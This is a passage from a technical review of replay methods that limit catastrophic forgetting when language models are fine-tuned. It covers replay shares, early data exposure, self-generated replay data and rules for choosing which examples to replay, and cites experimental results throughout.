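Larger models may also have alternatives to replay that take less training time. Kleiman, Dziugaite and colleagues (2025), in *Forget About It*, compared replay at about 10% of input tokens with a method that periodically blends the model's weights with those from the start of the current task. They trained Qwen3 models on four text-classification tasks in turn. At 1.7 billion parameters, average accuracy was 78.8% with replay, 78.4% with blending and 79.8% with both. In a separate comparison at 14 billion parameters, using adapters, blending reached 79.9%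 and replay 78.6%, and blending took 18.5% less training time. The gaps are small, but they suggest that a developer choosing between 5% and 10% replay should also test blending with no replay.

### Why a small share often goes a long way

In practice, replay prevents much of the forgetting at weights thousands of times smaller than joint training would imply. Thede and colleagues calculate that for Nemotron, which was pretrained on about 20 trillion tokens, weighting every old and new token equally would require a loss weight of about 4,000 on replay, a share of 99.98%.

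The simplified calculation used earlier for the KL penalty shows how this can happen. In a direction where the new loss has curvature $f$ and the old loss has curvature $h$, a replay weight of $\lambda$ shrinks the damage to the old loss to a fraction

$$\frac{1}{(1+\lambda h/f)^2}$$

of what it would have been without replay. Take a direction that matters 100 times as much to the old data as to the new. A weight of 0.1, or a share of 9%, removes over 99% of the damage there. In a direction that matters equally to both, the same weight removes only 17%, and removing 99% would take a weight of 9, or a share of 90%. Small shares prevent the careless damage, where the new task gains little from the change. What is left is real conflict between old and new, which is expensive to remove. This would produce the pattern in the legal and German runs, with a large early benefit and a long tail.

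Model capacity probably affects how much real conflict there is, as Marek and colleagues argue. The 33-billion-parameter LLaMA's mathematics recovered almost completely, which fits this, but 32% replay had a similar relative effect at every model size in the German runs, which does not. Scialom and colleagues instead credit pretraining for retention. Even T5-small, a far smaller model, kept most of what it learned in their sequence of tasks, while a randomly initialized 3-billion-parameter network did badly. This comparison is not decisive, because the random network never learned the tasks properly.

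Restoring a skill also takes less data than teaching it. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, math performance kept improving up to 110,000 examples, but 430 were enough to recover most of the ability lost in the second stage. The replayed examples seem to keep an existing ability in use, so they don't need to contain everything the model once learned.

Replayed examples need to cover each ability at risk, and their proportion in the training data doesn't measure that coverage. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) compared two replay buffers of about the same size. One held one biography of every person, and the other held two biographies of half of them. The model forgot noticeably less with the first. Drayson saw a similar gap while testing mixtures on a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron. Replaying chat and instruction-following examples raised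 the instruction-following score from 86.1 to 88.2, close to the original 88.7. The mathematics score had fallen from 85.8 to 81.7, and the same replay left it at 81.1. Other settings changed between those runs, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The right percentage therefore varies between projects, and shares chosen to improve the new task, as in Kotha and Liang's work, aren't comparable to shares chosen to limit forgetting. But developers can run the search on a smaller model. Thede and colleagues recorded which examples their algorithm chose while training the 4-billion-parameter Qwen on German, then trained the 35-billion-parameter Qwen on the same sequence. The larger model lost 5.0 points of accuracy, compared with 9.1 without replay and 4.4 with a fixed 32% share, and it learned the German text as well as the fixed-share model did.

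## Can replay improve the new task as well as protect the old ones?

Replay usually slows learning of the new task, if only a little. When Thede and colleagues adapted models to billions of tokens of legal or German text, the models learned less from that text when the replay share was 50% or more. But replay can improve learning of the new task when new data is scarce. Kotha and Liang found that models often learned a small specialised dataset better when general web text took up part of the fine-tuning stage, even though the web text was less relevant to the task.

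### A controlled test with scarce data

Kotha and Liang trained models of 150 million parameters from scratch, which let them control all the training data. Each run covered 4 billion tokens, counting repeats, mostly from C4. The target data was only 4 million tokens of FineMath (mathematics), StarCoder (code) or Flan (instructions with answers), repeated many times. They judged each model by its next-token loss on held-out target text, because models this small do no better than chance on downstream tests.

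Standard fine-tuning trained on all the web text first and then on the target data. The models could make up to 64 passes over the target data before the held-out loss began to rise. Each weight update processed about 4 million tokens, so one pass took one update. A whole run had 1,024 updates. With 64 passes, standard fine-tuning spent 960 updates on web text and then 64 on the target data. At a replay fraction of 75%, the last stage grew to 256 updates, 192 of them on web text, and the pretraining stage shrank to 768. Both schedules used the same amount of each kind of text, so a gain could not come from extra data or computing.

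A difference in loss is hard to interpret, so Kotha and Liang converted it into an amount of data. They chose a reference recipe that mixes the target data evenly through the whole run, trained it with between 4 and 64 million target tokens, and fitted a curve to the results:

$$L(D)=aD^{b}+c$$

For any other method, the curve gives the number of target tokens the reference recipe would need to reach that method's loss. One method's gain in data efficiency over another is the ratio of these numbers.

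Suppose the fitted curve for the reference recipe is $L(D)=1+2/\sqrt{D}$, with $D$ in millions of tokens. Standard fine-tuning on 4 million tokens reaches a loss of 2.0, the same as the reference recipe. Adding replay lowers the loss to 1.8 with the same 4 million tokens. The reference recipe would need $(2/0.8)^2=6.25$ million tokens to match that, so replay has the same effect as using 1.56 times as much data. These multipliers can look large beside the change in loss, which is only 10% here.

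Kotha and Liang also tested replay in mid-training, where the developer controls the whole run. The target data still comes last, but a single learning-rate schedule covers both stages. The rate stays constant for most of the run, then falls to zero over the last 10% of updates, when the loss drops fastest. The table gives the gains in data efficiency.

| Change to the training | Flan | FineMath | StarCoder |
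|---|---|---|---|
| Replay, compared with standard fine-tuning | 1.87× | 1.49× | 1.09× |
| Mid-training without replay, compared with standard fine-tuning | 2.77× | 6.37× | 9.92× |
| Replay, compared with mid-training without replay | 2.06× | 1.85× | 1.53× |
| Replay and earlier target data, compared with mid-training without replay | 4.80× | 2.49× | 1.53× |

A caption in the paper lists FineMath as having the highest replay gains, but the results section lists Flan. Replay also reduced forgetting of the web text, and its benefit to the target task stayed roughly constant as model size quadrupled.

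Switching to the mid-training schedule helped more than replay on all three targets, and far more on code. Developers who start from someone else's finished model cannot make that switch, because the learning rate has already fallen to zero by release. Kotha and Liang ask model makers to publish a checkpoint from before the learning rate drops, along with the optimizer's state. Until they do, replay is one of the few improvements available to people who can only change the fine-tuning stage.

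### Why general text might help a specialised task

Kotha and Liang suggest that fine-tuning may be unstable at the start. The training loss jumps during the first few updates, and the jump is larger at higher learning rates. Lowering the rate doesn't solve the problem, because higher rates still reach a lower final loss. Replay could shrink the jump by making the new data less different from the old, or it could simply add updates in which the model can recover. A run of only 64 updates leaves little time for recovery, but Kotha and Liang did not test whether the jump harms the final model.

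They also suggest that the model overfits, learning chance features of a small dataset along with its general patterns. They illustrate this with linear regression, where each output is a weighted sum of 400 inputs plus random noise. The model first estimates the weights from plentiful pretraining data. The new task has slightly different weights, so the model then estimates a correction, $\delta$, from a few fine-tuning examples. With fewer than 400 examples, it can fit every one exactly, including the noise, and can do worse than random guessing.

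Adding $m$ replayed examples restrains the correction. The model already predicts the replayed examples well, so only noise is left to explain in them, and any correction makes their predictions worse. With independent inputs of unit variance, the combined loss is on average

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(r_i-\delta\cdot x_i\big)^2+m\,\lVert\delta\rVert^2+\text{constant}$$

where $r_i$ is the error that pretraining left on new example $i$, and $x_i$ is that example's inputs. The middle term is a ridge penalty, a standard charge for large corrections, and more replay makes it stronger. In the simulation, a well-chosen ridge penalty did much better than the best amount of replay. A likely reason is that it applies the same restraint without the noise in the replayed examples.

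If the same were true of language models, developers could drop replay and penalise large changes directly. The usual penalty is weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, but it made little difference in the 150-million-parameter models and did worse than replay. It may be the wrong penalty for fine-tuning, where the weights should presumably be pulled towards their pretrained values instead. The toy example therefore makes overfitting a plausible explanation, but it does not show that replay is the best way to prevent it.

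Experiments on repeated data support the overfitting explanation. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) ran more than 2,000 training runs that mixed a scarce source, such as a limited supply of German, with plentiful general text. The best number of passes over the scarce data reached 15 to 20, compared with the four or so that earlier work had recommended for training on a single repeated source. They also found that the number of passes determined when overfitting began, regardless of the dataset size and mixing share that produced it. The safe number of passes differs between setups, however. Kotha and Liang's models tolerated 64 passes without any replay, probably because each pass was a single update.

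Earlier evidence for a gain on the new task was weaker. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, fine-tuned models of 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on 300,000 to 30 million tokens. On 900,000 tokens of company emails, a little replay lowered the loss on held-out emails and too much raised it, most visibly in small models. Overall, however, replay barely changed the best loss on the new data. They tested replay shares only up to 5%, whereas the lowest non-zero share in Kotha and Liang's experiments was 25%, so their shares may have been too low to show the benefit.

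### Does the gain hold in larger models?

Kotha and Liang tested fine-tuning with replay on two 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models. The runs with replay took more updates than those without, because the researchers could not shorten Llama's pretraining to compensate.

In a web-navigation experiment, an instruction-tuned model fine-tuned on a limited set of human demonstrations scored 32.86% without replay. Replaying general instruction data improved accuracy by up to 4.5%, while tuning the weight decay instead improved it by less than 2%. Replaying demonstrations from a different web-navigation dataset helped less than the general data. This fits the idea that replay works by keeping the model close to what it already knows, since otherwise extra practice at a similar task should have helped more. The model was tested offline, so the results don't show how often it would complete a task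 on a live website.

Replaying a public imitation of Llama's pretraining data while training the base model on 200 million Basque tokens raised accuracy on a Basque test of commonsense reasoning by up to 2%. Accuracy also rose in a run with 40 million Basque tokens. With more Basque data, replay improved next-token loss by less, as the overfitting explanation would predict, but it still improved accuracy. Both accuracy gains are modest, and each is the best result from several replay fractions.

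Mixing in general data also improved performance on medical questions. *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) compared 10 million tokens of medical questions and answers with a mixture of the same size that was 67.7% general instructions. The mixture did better, even though it contained only a third as much medical data. The general instructions may have taught the model to answer questions better, so the gain may have come as much from new learning as from protecting old skills.

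The quality of the general data seems to matter more for stronger models. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) added 9,000 general examples to 1,000 specialised ones. Even randomly chosen general examples improved Llama-3-8B-Instruct's results in most fields, but they often harmed those of Qwen3-8B, which started out better. On a test about privacy policies, random examples cut Qwen3-8B's gain from 14.2 points to 1.6. General data made up 90% of these mixtures, so a smaller share might have done less damage.

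None of these experiments used reinforcement learning. If replay improves the new task mainly by reducing overfitting to a fixed set of examples, it should help less in reinforcement learning, where the model keeps generating new responses. InstructGPT's results are consistent with this: mixing in pretraining data hardly changed labellers' preferences, and large coefficients on the pretraining loss lowered the reward on held-out prompts.

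### Replay or earlier exposure?

A developer who controls pretraining can instead include some of the target data from the start. In Kotha and Liang's experiments, this made replay much less helpful for mathematics and instructions. When 75% of the code data appeared during pretraining, replay in the last stage no longer helped with code and sometimes raised the loss.

Another team tested early exposure at a larger scale in 2026, calling it specialized pretraining. They trained one-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens of mostly general text, with 0.1% to 5% of the tokens drawn from a 300-million-token set of symbolic music, chemistry or mathematical proofs. At 5%, the model saw the specialised set about 33 times. They then fine-tuned every model on the same specialised data until the held-out loss stopped falling, so that models without early exposure had a chance to catch up.

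The models without early exposure did not catch up. Early exposure lowered the final loss by 2.0% on music, 1.5% on proofs and 0.8% on chemistry. On music, models with early exposure needed 1.75 times fewer pretraining tokens to match the best result without it. On proofs, a one-billion-parameter model with early exposure beat a three-billion-parameter model without it. Fine-tuning also did less damage to general knowledge in models with early exposure, because they needed to change less.

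The team then added replay to fine-tuning on the music data, at shares of 10% and 20%, and tuned the learning rate for each. Replay slowed overfitting, and the 10% share improved the final result for models that had not seen the music during pretraining. But those models still did much worse than models that had seen it and used no replay. The comparison may understate the benefit of replay, since 20% is below the smallest share that Kotha and Liang tried.

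Both groups found that replay can help a model learn new material, and that earlier exposure to that material usually helps more. Their results conflict on code. Specialized pretraining gave its largest gains on subjects that were rare in the general text, which suggests that code should benefit from earlier exposure, since C4's filters remove it. But code was the only target in Kotha and Liang's experiments where earlier exposure added nothing to replay, with a gain of 1.53 times either way. Neither group explains the conflict, and a single result from 150-million-parameter models is not enough to resolve it.

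Early exposure can also cause overfitting. With a music set of only 3 million tokens, it helped in a 40-billion-token pretraining run but could do harm in longer ones. At a 0.1% share, training makes about 13 passes over that set in 40 billion tokens and 67 in 200 billion. For a 30-million-token set, adding the music only in the last 20 billion tokens worked better than including it throughout. Kotha and Liang's target set was about as small as the 3-million-token one, but they tuned the number of passes in mid-training and chose 32, the most they could make before the models overfit. That may be why early exposure still helped.

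Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, trained 160-million-parameter models on either a mixture of 20% code and 80% web text or code alone, then fine-tuned both on Python. The mixture led to a lower loss on the new task, Python (2.134 against 2.219), and on the old one, web text (5.079 against 5.369). But the mixture models first saw code after 12.6 billion tokens and the others after 83 billion, so earlier exposure to code could explain the result as much as replay does. In a separate test, a high share of code worked best when it started early and was harmful when it started late, so a developer who starts late cannot compensate by using a higher share of code.

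The best choice also depends on whether the model will undergo more training. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, gave their models one pass over music data, divided between pretraining and a later stage devoted to music. The models learned music best when all the data went to the later stage. But after further fine-tuning on chemistry, the models that had seen more of the music data during pretraining retained it better. Specialized pretraining showed an immediate gain partly because it added passes over the data, whereas here any data used in pretraining was removed from the later stage.

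Feng and colleagues explain the better retention with a simplified linear network. Without early exposure, the network has no features specific to music, so it learns music by altering features that other tasks share, and fine-tuning on chemistry then overwrites them. With early exposure, it develops separate music features that fine-tuning on chemistry doesn't change. In 135-million-parameter models, adding 1% replayed web text while the model learned music improved retention beyond early exposure alone. At one billion parameters, replay helped less with retaining music but still helped protect general knowledge.

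## What can be replayed when the original training data is unavailable?

Most people who fine-tune a model did not pretrain it and cannot get its pretraining data. Meta, Alibaba and Mistral publish the weights of their models but keep the training text private. OLMo and Nemotron are exceptions, because their developers publish both. Without the original data, people can replay a public dataset that resembles it, as Kotha and Liang did for Llama, or use self-generated replay, in which the model generates the replay text.

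### Early generative replay

Robins's pseudopatterns (1995) paired random inputs with the old network's outputs. Shin, Lee and colleagues replaced the random inputs with realistic ones in *Continual Learning with Deep Generative Replay* (2017). They trained two networks, a generator that imitates the inputs seen so far and a solver that labels them. Before each new task, the old generator produces inputs, the old solver labels them, and the next pair of networks trains on a mixture of these and the new data. On handwritten digits with the pixels shuffled differently for each task, the solver kept almost all its accuracy on the old tasks. Replaying random noise with recorded labels did not help. The method matches training on all the real data only if the generator is perfect.

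A language model can generate its own replay data while learning to solve tasks. Sun, Ho and Lee (2019), in *LAMOL*, trained the smallest GPT-2 model on five tasks in turn, including answering questions and writing database queries. The model learned both to answer each task's questions and to write whole examples after a special marker. When it replayed generated examples equal to 20% of each new dataset, its average score at the end of the sequence was 73.1, compared with 76.0 when it replayed real old examples and 51.5 without replay.

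### Self-Synthesized Rehearsal

Larger models can write examples without special training. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Self-Synthesized Rehearsal* (Huang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) used this ability to replace stored examples when training a model on a sequence of instruction tasks.

The first step is to show the original base model two examples of an earlier task, which it continues with a new instruction and answer. Changing the order of the examples and sampling repeatedly gives variety. This step uses the base model because fine-tuning on narrow tasks weakens a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt.

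The base model never learned the earlier tasks, so many of its answers are poor. The researchers therefore replace its answers with the latest fine-tuned model's answers to the same instructions. They then sort the examples into 20 clusters by similarity and keep those nearest the centre of each, up to 10% of the size of the original dataset. The selected examples stay in the training mix for all later tasks.

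The table gives the average score across all tasks at the end of the sequence, measured by overlap with reference answers. Wang and colleagues' *SEE* used the same benchmark tasks and reported identical figures for real replay.

| Llama-2-7B | No replay | 1% real | 10% real | Self-synthesized | All tasks at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tasks (mean of three orders) | 19.0 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 52.2 | 53.1 |
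| 10 tasks | 17.3 | 60.6 | 61.5 | 63.2 | 64.7 |

The generated examples worked better than real ones. To find out why, Huang, Cui and colleagues kept real instructions but replaced the answers with the latest model's own. These mixed examples also beat fully real ones, so much of the advantage seems to come from training on the model's own answers, as it does in reinforcement learning.

The method still used real data for its demonstrations, which came from 1% of each earlier dataset, or 20 examples. But in one task order, demonstrations from outside the training data gave almost the same score (52.5 versus 52.6), so a developer could probably write demonstrations by hand. Using a different base model to write the examples did no harm. Skipping the second round of answers increased forgetting. The clustering made little difference, and choosing examples at random sometimes worked better.

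The researchers also tested whether the method protects general abilities by training Alpaca-7B on five new tasks. ChatGPT then compared its answers to general requests with GPT-4 Turbo's. Without replay, Alpaca's win rate fell from 21.1% to 8.8%, and its accuracy on academic knowledge fell from 41.0% to 34.1%. With about 520 generated examples in the style of Alpaca's original instruction data, the win rate was 19.7% and accuracy was 37.1%. Replay recovered almost 90% of the loss in conversation but less than half of the loss in knowledge. Replaying ten times as many real Alpaca examples gave no higher knowledge accuracy (36.4%), probably because instruction data covers too little academic knowledge.

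### Reconstructing a model's instruction data

Huang, Cui and colleagues knew which tasks they wanted to protect, but someone who downloads a finished chat model doesn't know which instructions its developer trained it on. Ding and Wang (2025), in *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting*, tried to recover those instructions from the model. They gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct only the marker that opens a user's turn, and it wrote a plausible user request. They repeated this 100,000 times. Many of the requests concerned code, mathematics and reasoning, which public instruction datasets often under-represent.

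Llama, GPT-4 and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct each wrote three answers to every request. The same three models scored all nine answers on a five-point scale, and the one with the highest average went into the replay data. Ding and Wang then fine-tuned Llama on a mixture of 17% medical questions and 83% replay, and compared their replay data with eight public instruction datasets mixed in the same proportions. The table shows average scores on four general tests, which cover academic reasoning, graduate-level science, following instructions and hard mathematics.

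| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 39.00 |
| Reconstructed instructions, best of nine answers from three models | 39.21 |
| Reconstructed instructions, best of three answers from Llama | 39.06 |
| Reconstructed instructions, one answer from Llama | 38.81 |
| Best public dataset (Evol-Instruct) | 38.81 |
| Worst public dataset (GenQA) | 35.91 |

The choice of public dataset clearly matters, since the mathematics score fell from 23.3 to 15.4 with GenQA. The evidence for the reconstruction method is weaker. Llama's single answers to its own instructions only tied with the best public dataset, and the full method's small gain over the original model came entirely from instruction following. Llama may also have learned something new from GPT-4's answers, which is a different benefit from preserving old skills.

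Ding and Wang did not include a model fine-tuned on the medical data alone, so their results don't show how much forgetting the replay prevented. There may have been little to prevent, since they made only one pass over the data at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. They also published no medical scores in their comparison. Training with 83% replay takes about six times as long as training on the medical data alone, which is hard to justify if the model would have forgotten little without it.

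### Sampling from a bare start token

Instruction tuning usually computes the loss only on response tokens, so Marek and colleagues doubt that instruction-tuned models can reliably write the user's side of a conversation. Ding and Wang's experiment suggests that a 70-billion-parameter model can do it well enough to be useful. Marek and colleagues avoided the problem by prompting the model with only the token that marks the start of a document. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct responded with text like its pretraining data. Its first three samples were the start of a paper on a medical trial, an essay on Cinderella and a Python script. *Context-Free Synthetic Data Mitigates Forgetting* (Bansal and Sanghavi, 2025) had already used the same technique.

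On text sampled this way, the next-token loss equals the KL divergence between the two models over whole documents, apart from a constant, as derived earlier. That divergence is also the average over documents of the KL losses added up token by token:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\mathrm{old}}\,\|\,p_\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\mathrm{old}}}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\mathrm{old}}(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\big)$$

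Here $x_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$. The two losses therefore penalise the same changes on average.

The KL loss is less noisy, and the gradients show by how much. A network gives every possible token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Let $p_{\mathrm{old}}(v\mid h)$ be the old model's probability for the next token $v$ after the text $h$. The KL loss has gradient $p_\theta-p_{\mathrm{old}}$ with respect to the scores, which is zero at the start of fine-tuning, when the models are identical. The next-token loss has gradient $p_\theta-e_z$, where $e_z$ is 1 for the sampled token $z$ and 0 for the others. This averages to the same value over many samples, but any single sample pushes the model away from its starting point, with an average squared size of

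$$1-\sum_v p_{\mathrm{old}}(v\mid h)^2$$

Sampling a word from the old model adds noise, which can be measured as one minus the sum of the squared word probabilities. If the old model gives three words probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, the noise is 0.62. If it is 99% sure of one word, the noise is about 0.02. The noise is therefore greatest where the text is hardest to predict, and small batches make it worse.

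On text from another source, the next-token loss and the KL loss have different optima. If the next token follows some other distribution $q$, the average next-token loss is a constant plus $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_\theta)$, which is smallest when the model matches $q$. The KL loss on the same text is still smallest when the model's predictions match those of its earlier version.

Marek and colleagues tested both losses on real and generated text. They pretrained a 205-million-parameter model on 30 billion tokens of educational web pages, then fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematics with a replay weight of 10. The KL loss caused the least forgetting, and generated text worked as well as the real pretraining data. The next-token loss was only slightly worse. LoRA learned less mathematics than ordinary fine-tuning and forgot more. In the models they pretrained themselves, each sample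 began with a token identifying the corpus, because a start token alone would not have specified which kind of text to generate.

In the Verilog experiment, substitute text from OLMo 3 increased forgetting under the next-token loss. We would expect this from the calculation if OLMo's text differs enough from Llama's. With the KL loss, Llama's own samples and the OLMo text each removed nearly all the forgetting. A developer who can run the old model during training therefore has much more freedom in choosing text.

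Bansal and Sanghavi compared generated text with a model's true pretraining data as replay. They fine-tuned OLMo-1B on worked mathematics problems with the next-token loss, using the same number of training steps in every run. Percentages in the table are the amount of replay relative to the mathematics data.

| OLMo-1B | General tests (average) | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 29.5 | 1.6 |
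| No replay | 23.6 | 29.5 |
| Real pretraining text, 100% | 24.7 | 15.1 |
| Generated text, 100% | 27.4 | 26.0 |
| Generated text, 50% | 28.2 | 29.3 |
| Generated text, 10% | 27.6 | 28.4 |

Generated text equal to 10% of the new data recovered about two thirds of the drop in the general average and lowered the mathematics score by only a point. The poor result for real pretraining text is surprising. Bansal and Sanghavi suggest that web text is too noisy, but Marek and colleagues saw only a slight disadvantage for the next-token loss, and neither team has explained the difference. The general average is a rough measure, because a quarter of it comes from an academic knowledge test on which OLMo-1B scored around chance even before fine-tuning.

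Their second model was R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which reasons at length before answering. Samples it generated from only a start token contained traces of this habit, such as the word "Wait" before a correction. After fine-tuning on medical reasoning, the model corrected itself about half as often on medical questions, and its score on a mathematics competition fell from 45.0% to 35.8%. With self-generated replay, the competition score rose to 51.7%, and average accuracy on medical questions improved from 48.1% to 52.5%. The competition has only 30 problems, so the apparent gain over the original model is two problems.

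### Documents or answers to instructions

Samples from a bare start token mostly resemble documents, but people use chat models by giving them instructions. In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) tested whether this difference matters. They fine-tuned three chat models of about 4 billion parameters on 9,600 short questions and answers about new facts, either biomedical or from engineering documents. Without replay, scores on four tests that require written answers fell by between 28 and 45 points on average. Scores on a fifth test, which checks academic knowledge by comparing the probabilities of the answer options, fell by only 0.4 points. The models had learned to be brief, and on prompts that test instruction following, the typical response shrank from 190 words to 20. A request for a letter to a friend produced a single sentence.

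They then tried several kinds of replay at the same weight, with as many replayed sequences as new ones. The table shows averages over three models and two subjects.

| Replayed text | Loss used | Points lost on five general tests | Points gained on new facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 28.1 | 15.2 |
| The new task's answers | KL | 20.6 | 14.0 |
| Samples from a bare start token | KL | 9.2 | 15.6 |
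| General instructions, dataset's answers | Next-token | 7.5 | 15.7 |
| General instructions, model's own answers | Next-token | 3.1 | 15.0 |
| General instructions, model's own answers | KL | 2.4 | 15.5 |

Replaying the model's own answers to general instructions prevented over 90% of the forgetting and barely reduced learning of the new facts. As in Self-Synthesized Rehearsal, the source of the answers mattered. Replaying the dataset's answers instead led to about 2.4 times as much forgetting. Whether the loss was next-token or KL made little difference.

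A KL penalty on the new task's answers did little to prevent forgetting because it acts in the same context that fine-tuning is trying to change. *Towards Continual Learning* (2026) reports a similar result with Qwen3-8B. Weak penalties on the new responses barely affected forgetting, while stronger ones could slow learning without restoring the old abilities.

In Shi and colleagues' experiments, samples from a bare start token prevented two thirds of the loss, a good result, but Marek and colleagues reported nearly eliminating it. The two teams measured different things. Marek and colleagues used three question-answering benchmarks of knowledge and science, which may not detect that a model has stopped writing full answers. Shi and colleagues also used their own training settings, and the start-token samples might have prevented more of the loss with a different replay weight.

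For a chat model, these results favour replaying answers to instructions. Shi and colleagues generated the 9,600 answers once per model and reused them for both subjects, and each biomedical training run took at most 2.2 hours on one GPU. But the instructions covered instruction following, academic questions, mathematics, code and translation, which is close to what the general tests measure. The experiment does not show whether the method protects abilities missing from the replay, such as refusing harmful requests or handling long documents.

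### Jupiter-N, a released model with both kinds of replay

Locai Labs replayed both original and generated data when it adapted Jupiter-N, a 120-billion-parameter model, to Welsh and British culture. The training data for the base model, Nemotron, is public, so the developers did not need generated data as a substitute. They used it because they could aim it at particular skills.

The training mixture had about 116,000 examples, of which 22% were replay. About 15,000 of the replay examples came from Nemotron's original instruction data. The original model generated the other 10,000 or so, including 8,200 answers to public chat prompts and 2,060 long reasoning traces. Some of the generated answers had visible reasoning and some did not, to preserve the option of switching reasoning off.

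Drayson reports that Jupiter-N scored 94.0% on school mathematics, against 93.6% for Nemotron, and improved from 37.4% to 41.8% on a demanding test of instruction following with reasoning switched off. Nobody trained a 120-billion-parameter version without replay, so how much replay contributed is unknown. Locai Labs also trained only a small LoRA add-on for a single pass, which may have limited the forgetting even without replay. The gain in instruction following may come from training on 15,000 more examples of that skill.

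Tests on a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model give some reason to combine generated replay with the original data. With generated replay but no original data, the model's instruction-following score with reasoning switched off fell from 83.7 to 80.0, and then to 76.9 when the developers added Welsh conversations. They responded by including the original data in the final mixture. The learning rate and other settings also changed between runs, so these results don't isolate the effect of either source.

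### Copied mistakes and missing skills

Self-generated replay preserves a model's mistakes along with its skills. This does little harm if the aim is to keep the old behaviour, but it is a problem when fine-tuning is meant to correct it. Bansal and Sanghavi tried replaying OLMo-1B's own answers to the new mathematics questions alongside the correct ones, which gave the model two different answers to the same question. Its mathematics score was 19.7, compared with 29.5 without replay. Developers should therefore keep the subject of the new training out of the generated data, or check the answers first. Huang, Cui and colleagues also warn that generated examples may contain unsafe content. Developers can deliberately generate refusals for replay, but a random sample is unlikely to contain many.

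Rare skills are harder to protect. If a fraction $s$ of a model's samples use some skill, the chance that $N$ samples contain no example of it is $(1-s)^N$. For a skill that appears once in 10,000 samples, a set of 9,600 has a 38% chance of missing it. Common sampling settings make this worse. Bansal and Sanghavi sampled at each step only from the most probable tokens that together made up 95% of the probability, so the rarest continuations never appeared. Their samples therefore don't quite follow the old model's distribution, and training on them with the next-token loss makes rare continuations even less likely.

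*Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* proposes getting more varied samples by prompting the model with the tokens that contribute most to its attention, then removing near-duplicates. Choosing the instructions by hand, as Shi and colleagues did, is simpler but protects only the skills someone thought to include. Neither approach helps a model with no spare capacity, a separate limit Marek and colleagues also found.

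Errors can build up over a long series of tasks, because each model learns from samples written by a model that has already forgotten something. Sun and colleagues calculated that if all tasks share one marker and the generated data equals 1% of the new data, the first task makes up about 1% of training during the second task and 0.01% during the third. They fixed this by giving each task its own marker, which requires a list of the tasks. Self-Synthesized Rehearsal avoids some of the decay by storing the examples it generates for each task, so later models don't have to recreate them.

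*Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a much longer sequence. It trained a model to memorise 100 sets of 50 or 100 questions and answers, one set after another. Before each new set, a frozen copy of the previous model wrote 300 replay texts from a single marker, which by the last set was only about three for each earlier set. Without any protection against forgetting, the model remembered 1.2% of all the answers, and no single method, including generated replay, raised the average above 8.1%. Combining replay with three other methods raised it to 34.9%. The most useful of the three was a separate LoRA add-on for each set, merged into the weights before the next set began. With every method tested, the model still lost substantial accuracy on general tests of mathematics and knowledge.

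## Which examples are worth replaying?

A replay buffer usually holds a small part of the earlier data, such as 300 examples out of 15,000. The simplest way to choose them is at random. Researchers have proposed many rules meant to do better, such as favouring text the model finds hard or tasks that differ most from the new one. Some do much worse than random replay. Others beat it, usually by a point or two, but part of that gain can disappear when random replay gets the same computing time.

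### Why random sampling is a strong baseline

When data arrives in a stream, the usual way to fill a buffer is reservoir sampling. The training code stores the first $m$ examples. When example number $i$ arrives, the code stores it with probability $m/i$, in place of a randomly chosen earlier one. After $N$ examples, each has the same chance, $m/N$, of being in the buffer $M$. If $g_i$ is the gradient of example $i$, then

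$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j\in M} g_j\Big]=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i$$

Replaying old examples chosen uniformly at random pushes the model, on average, in the same direction as training on all the old data would. A rule that favours particular examples does not. It also requires predicting which examples the model will get worse at during later training, often before the later data exists.

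*SuRe* (Hazard, Fountas and colleagues, 2025) cites two earlier comparisons, one in reinforcement learning and one in language tasks. In both, random sampling performed best and keeping the most surprising examples performed poorly.

When tasks differ in size, reservoir sampling keeps few examples from the small ones. If the buffer holds 300 of 15,000 examples, a task with 250 examples gets about five places. Drawing the same number at random from every task avoids this, and is a fairer baseline for judging any selection rule that also gives each task a quota.

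### Keeping the most surprising examples

Hazard and colleagues also selected examples by surprise, but with equal quotas for each dataset. The surprise of a sequence is its average next-token loss. Before training on a new dataset, their method, SuRe, computes the surprise of every sequence in it and selects those with the highest values. A buffer of $S$ examples holds $S/d$ from each of the $d$ datasets seen so far. If the buffer holds 300 examples, the first dataset fills it, two datasets get 150 places each, and fifteen get 20 each.

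The argument for this rule is that sequences with a high loss tend to have large gradients, so they contribute most to the total gradient of the old data. Suppose that 90 old examples each have a gradient of 1 and another ten have a gradient of 11. The average is 2, and the ten supply more than half of the total. But a buffer of only those ten has an average gradient of 11. Importance sampling, the statistical method behind the argument, corrects for this by dividing each example's gradient by its chance of selection. SuRe doesn't make this correction, so its replay puts the most weight on difficult examples and may neglect ordinary ones. Hazard and colleagues acknowledge that a general proof would need extra assumptions, and they rely on experiments instead.

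They combine the buffer with two LoRA adapters on a frozen model. The fast adapter trains on new and replayed examples. After each update, the slow adapter moves a little towards it:

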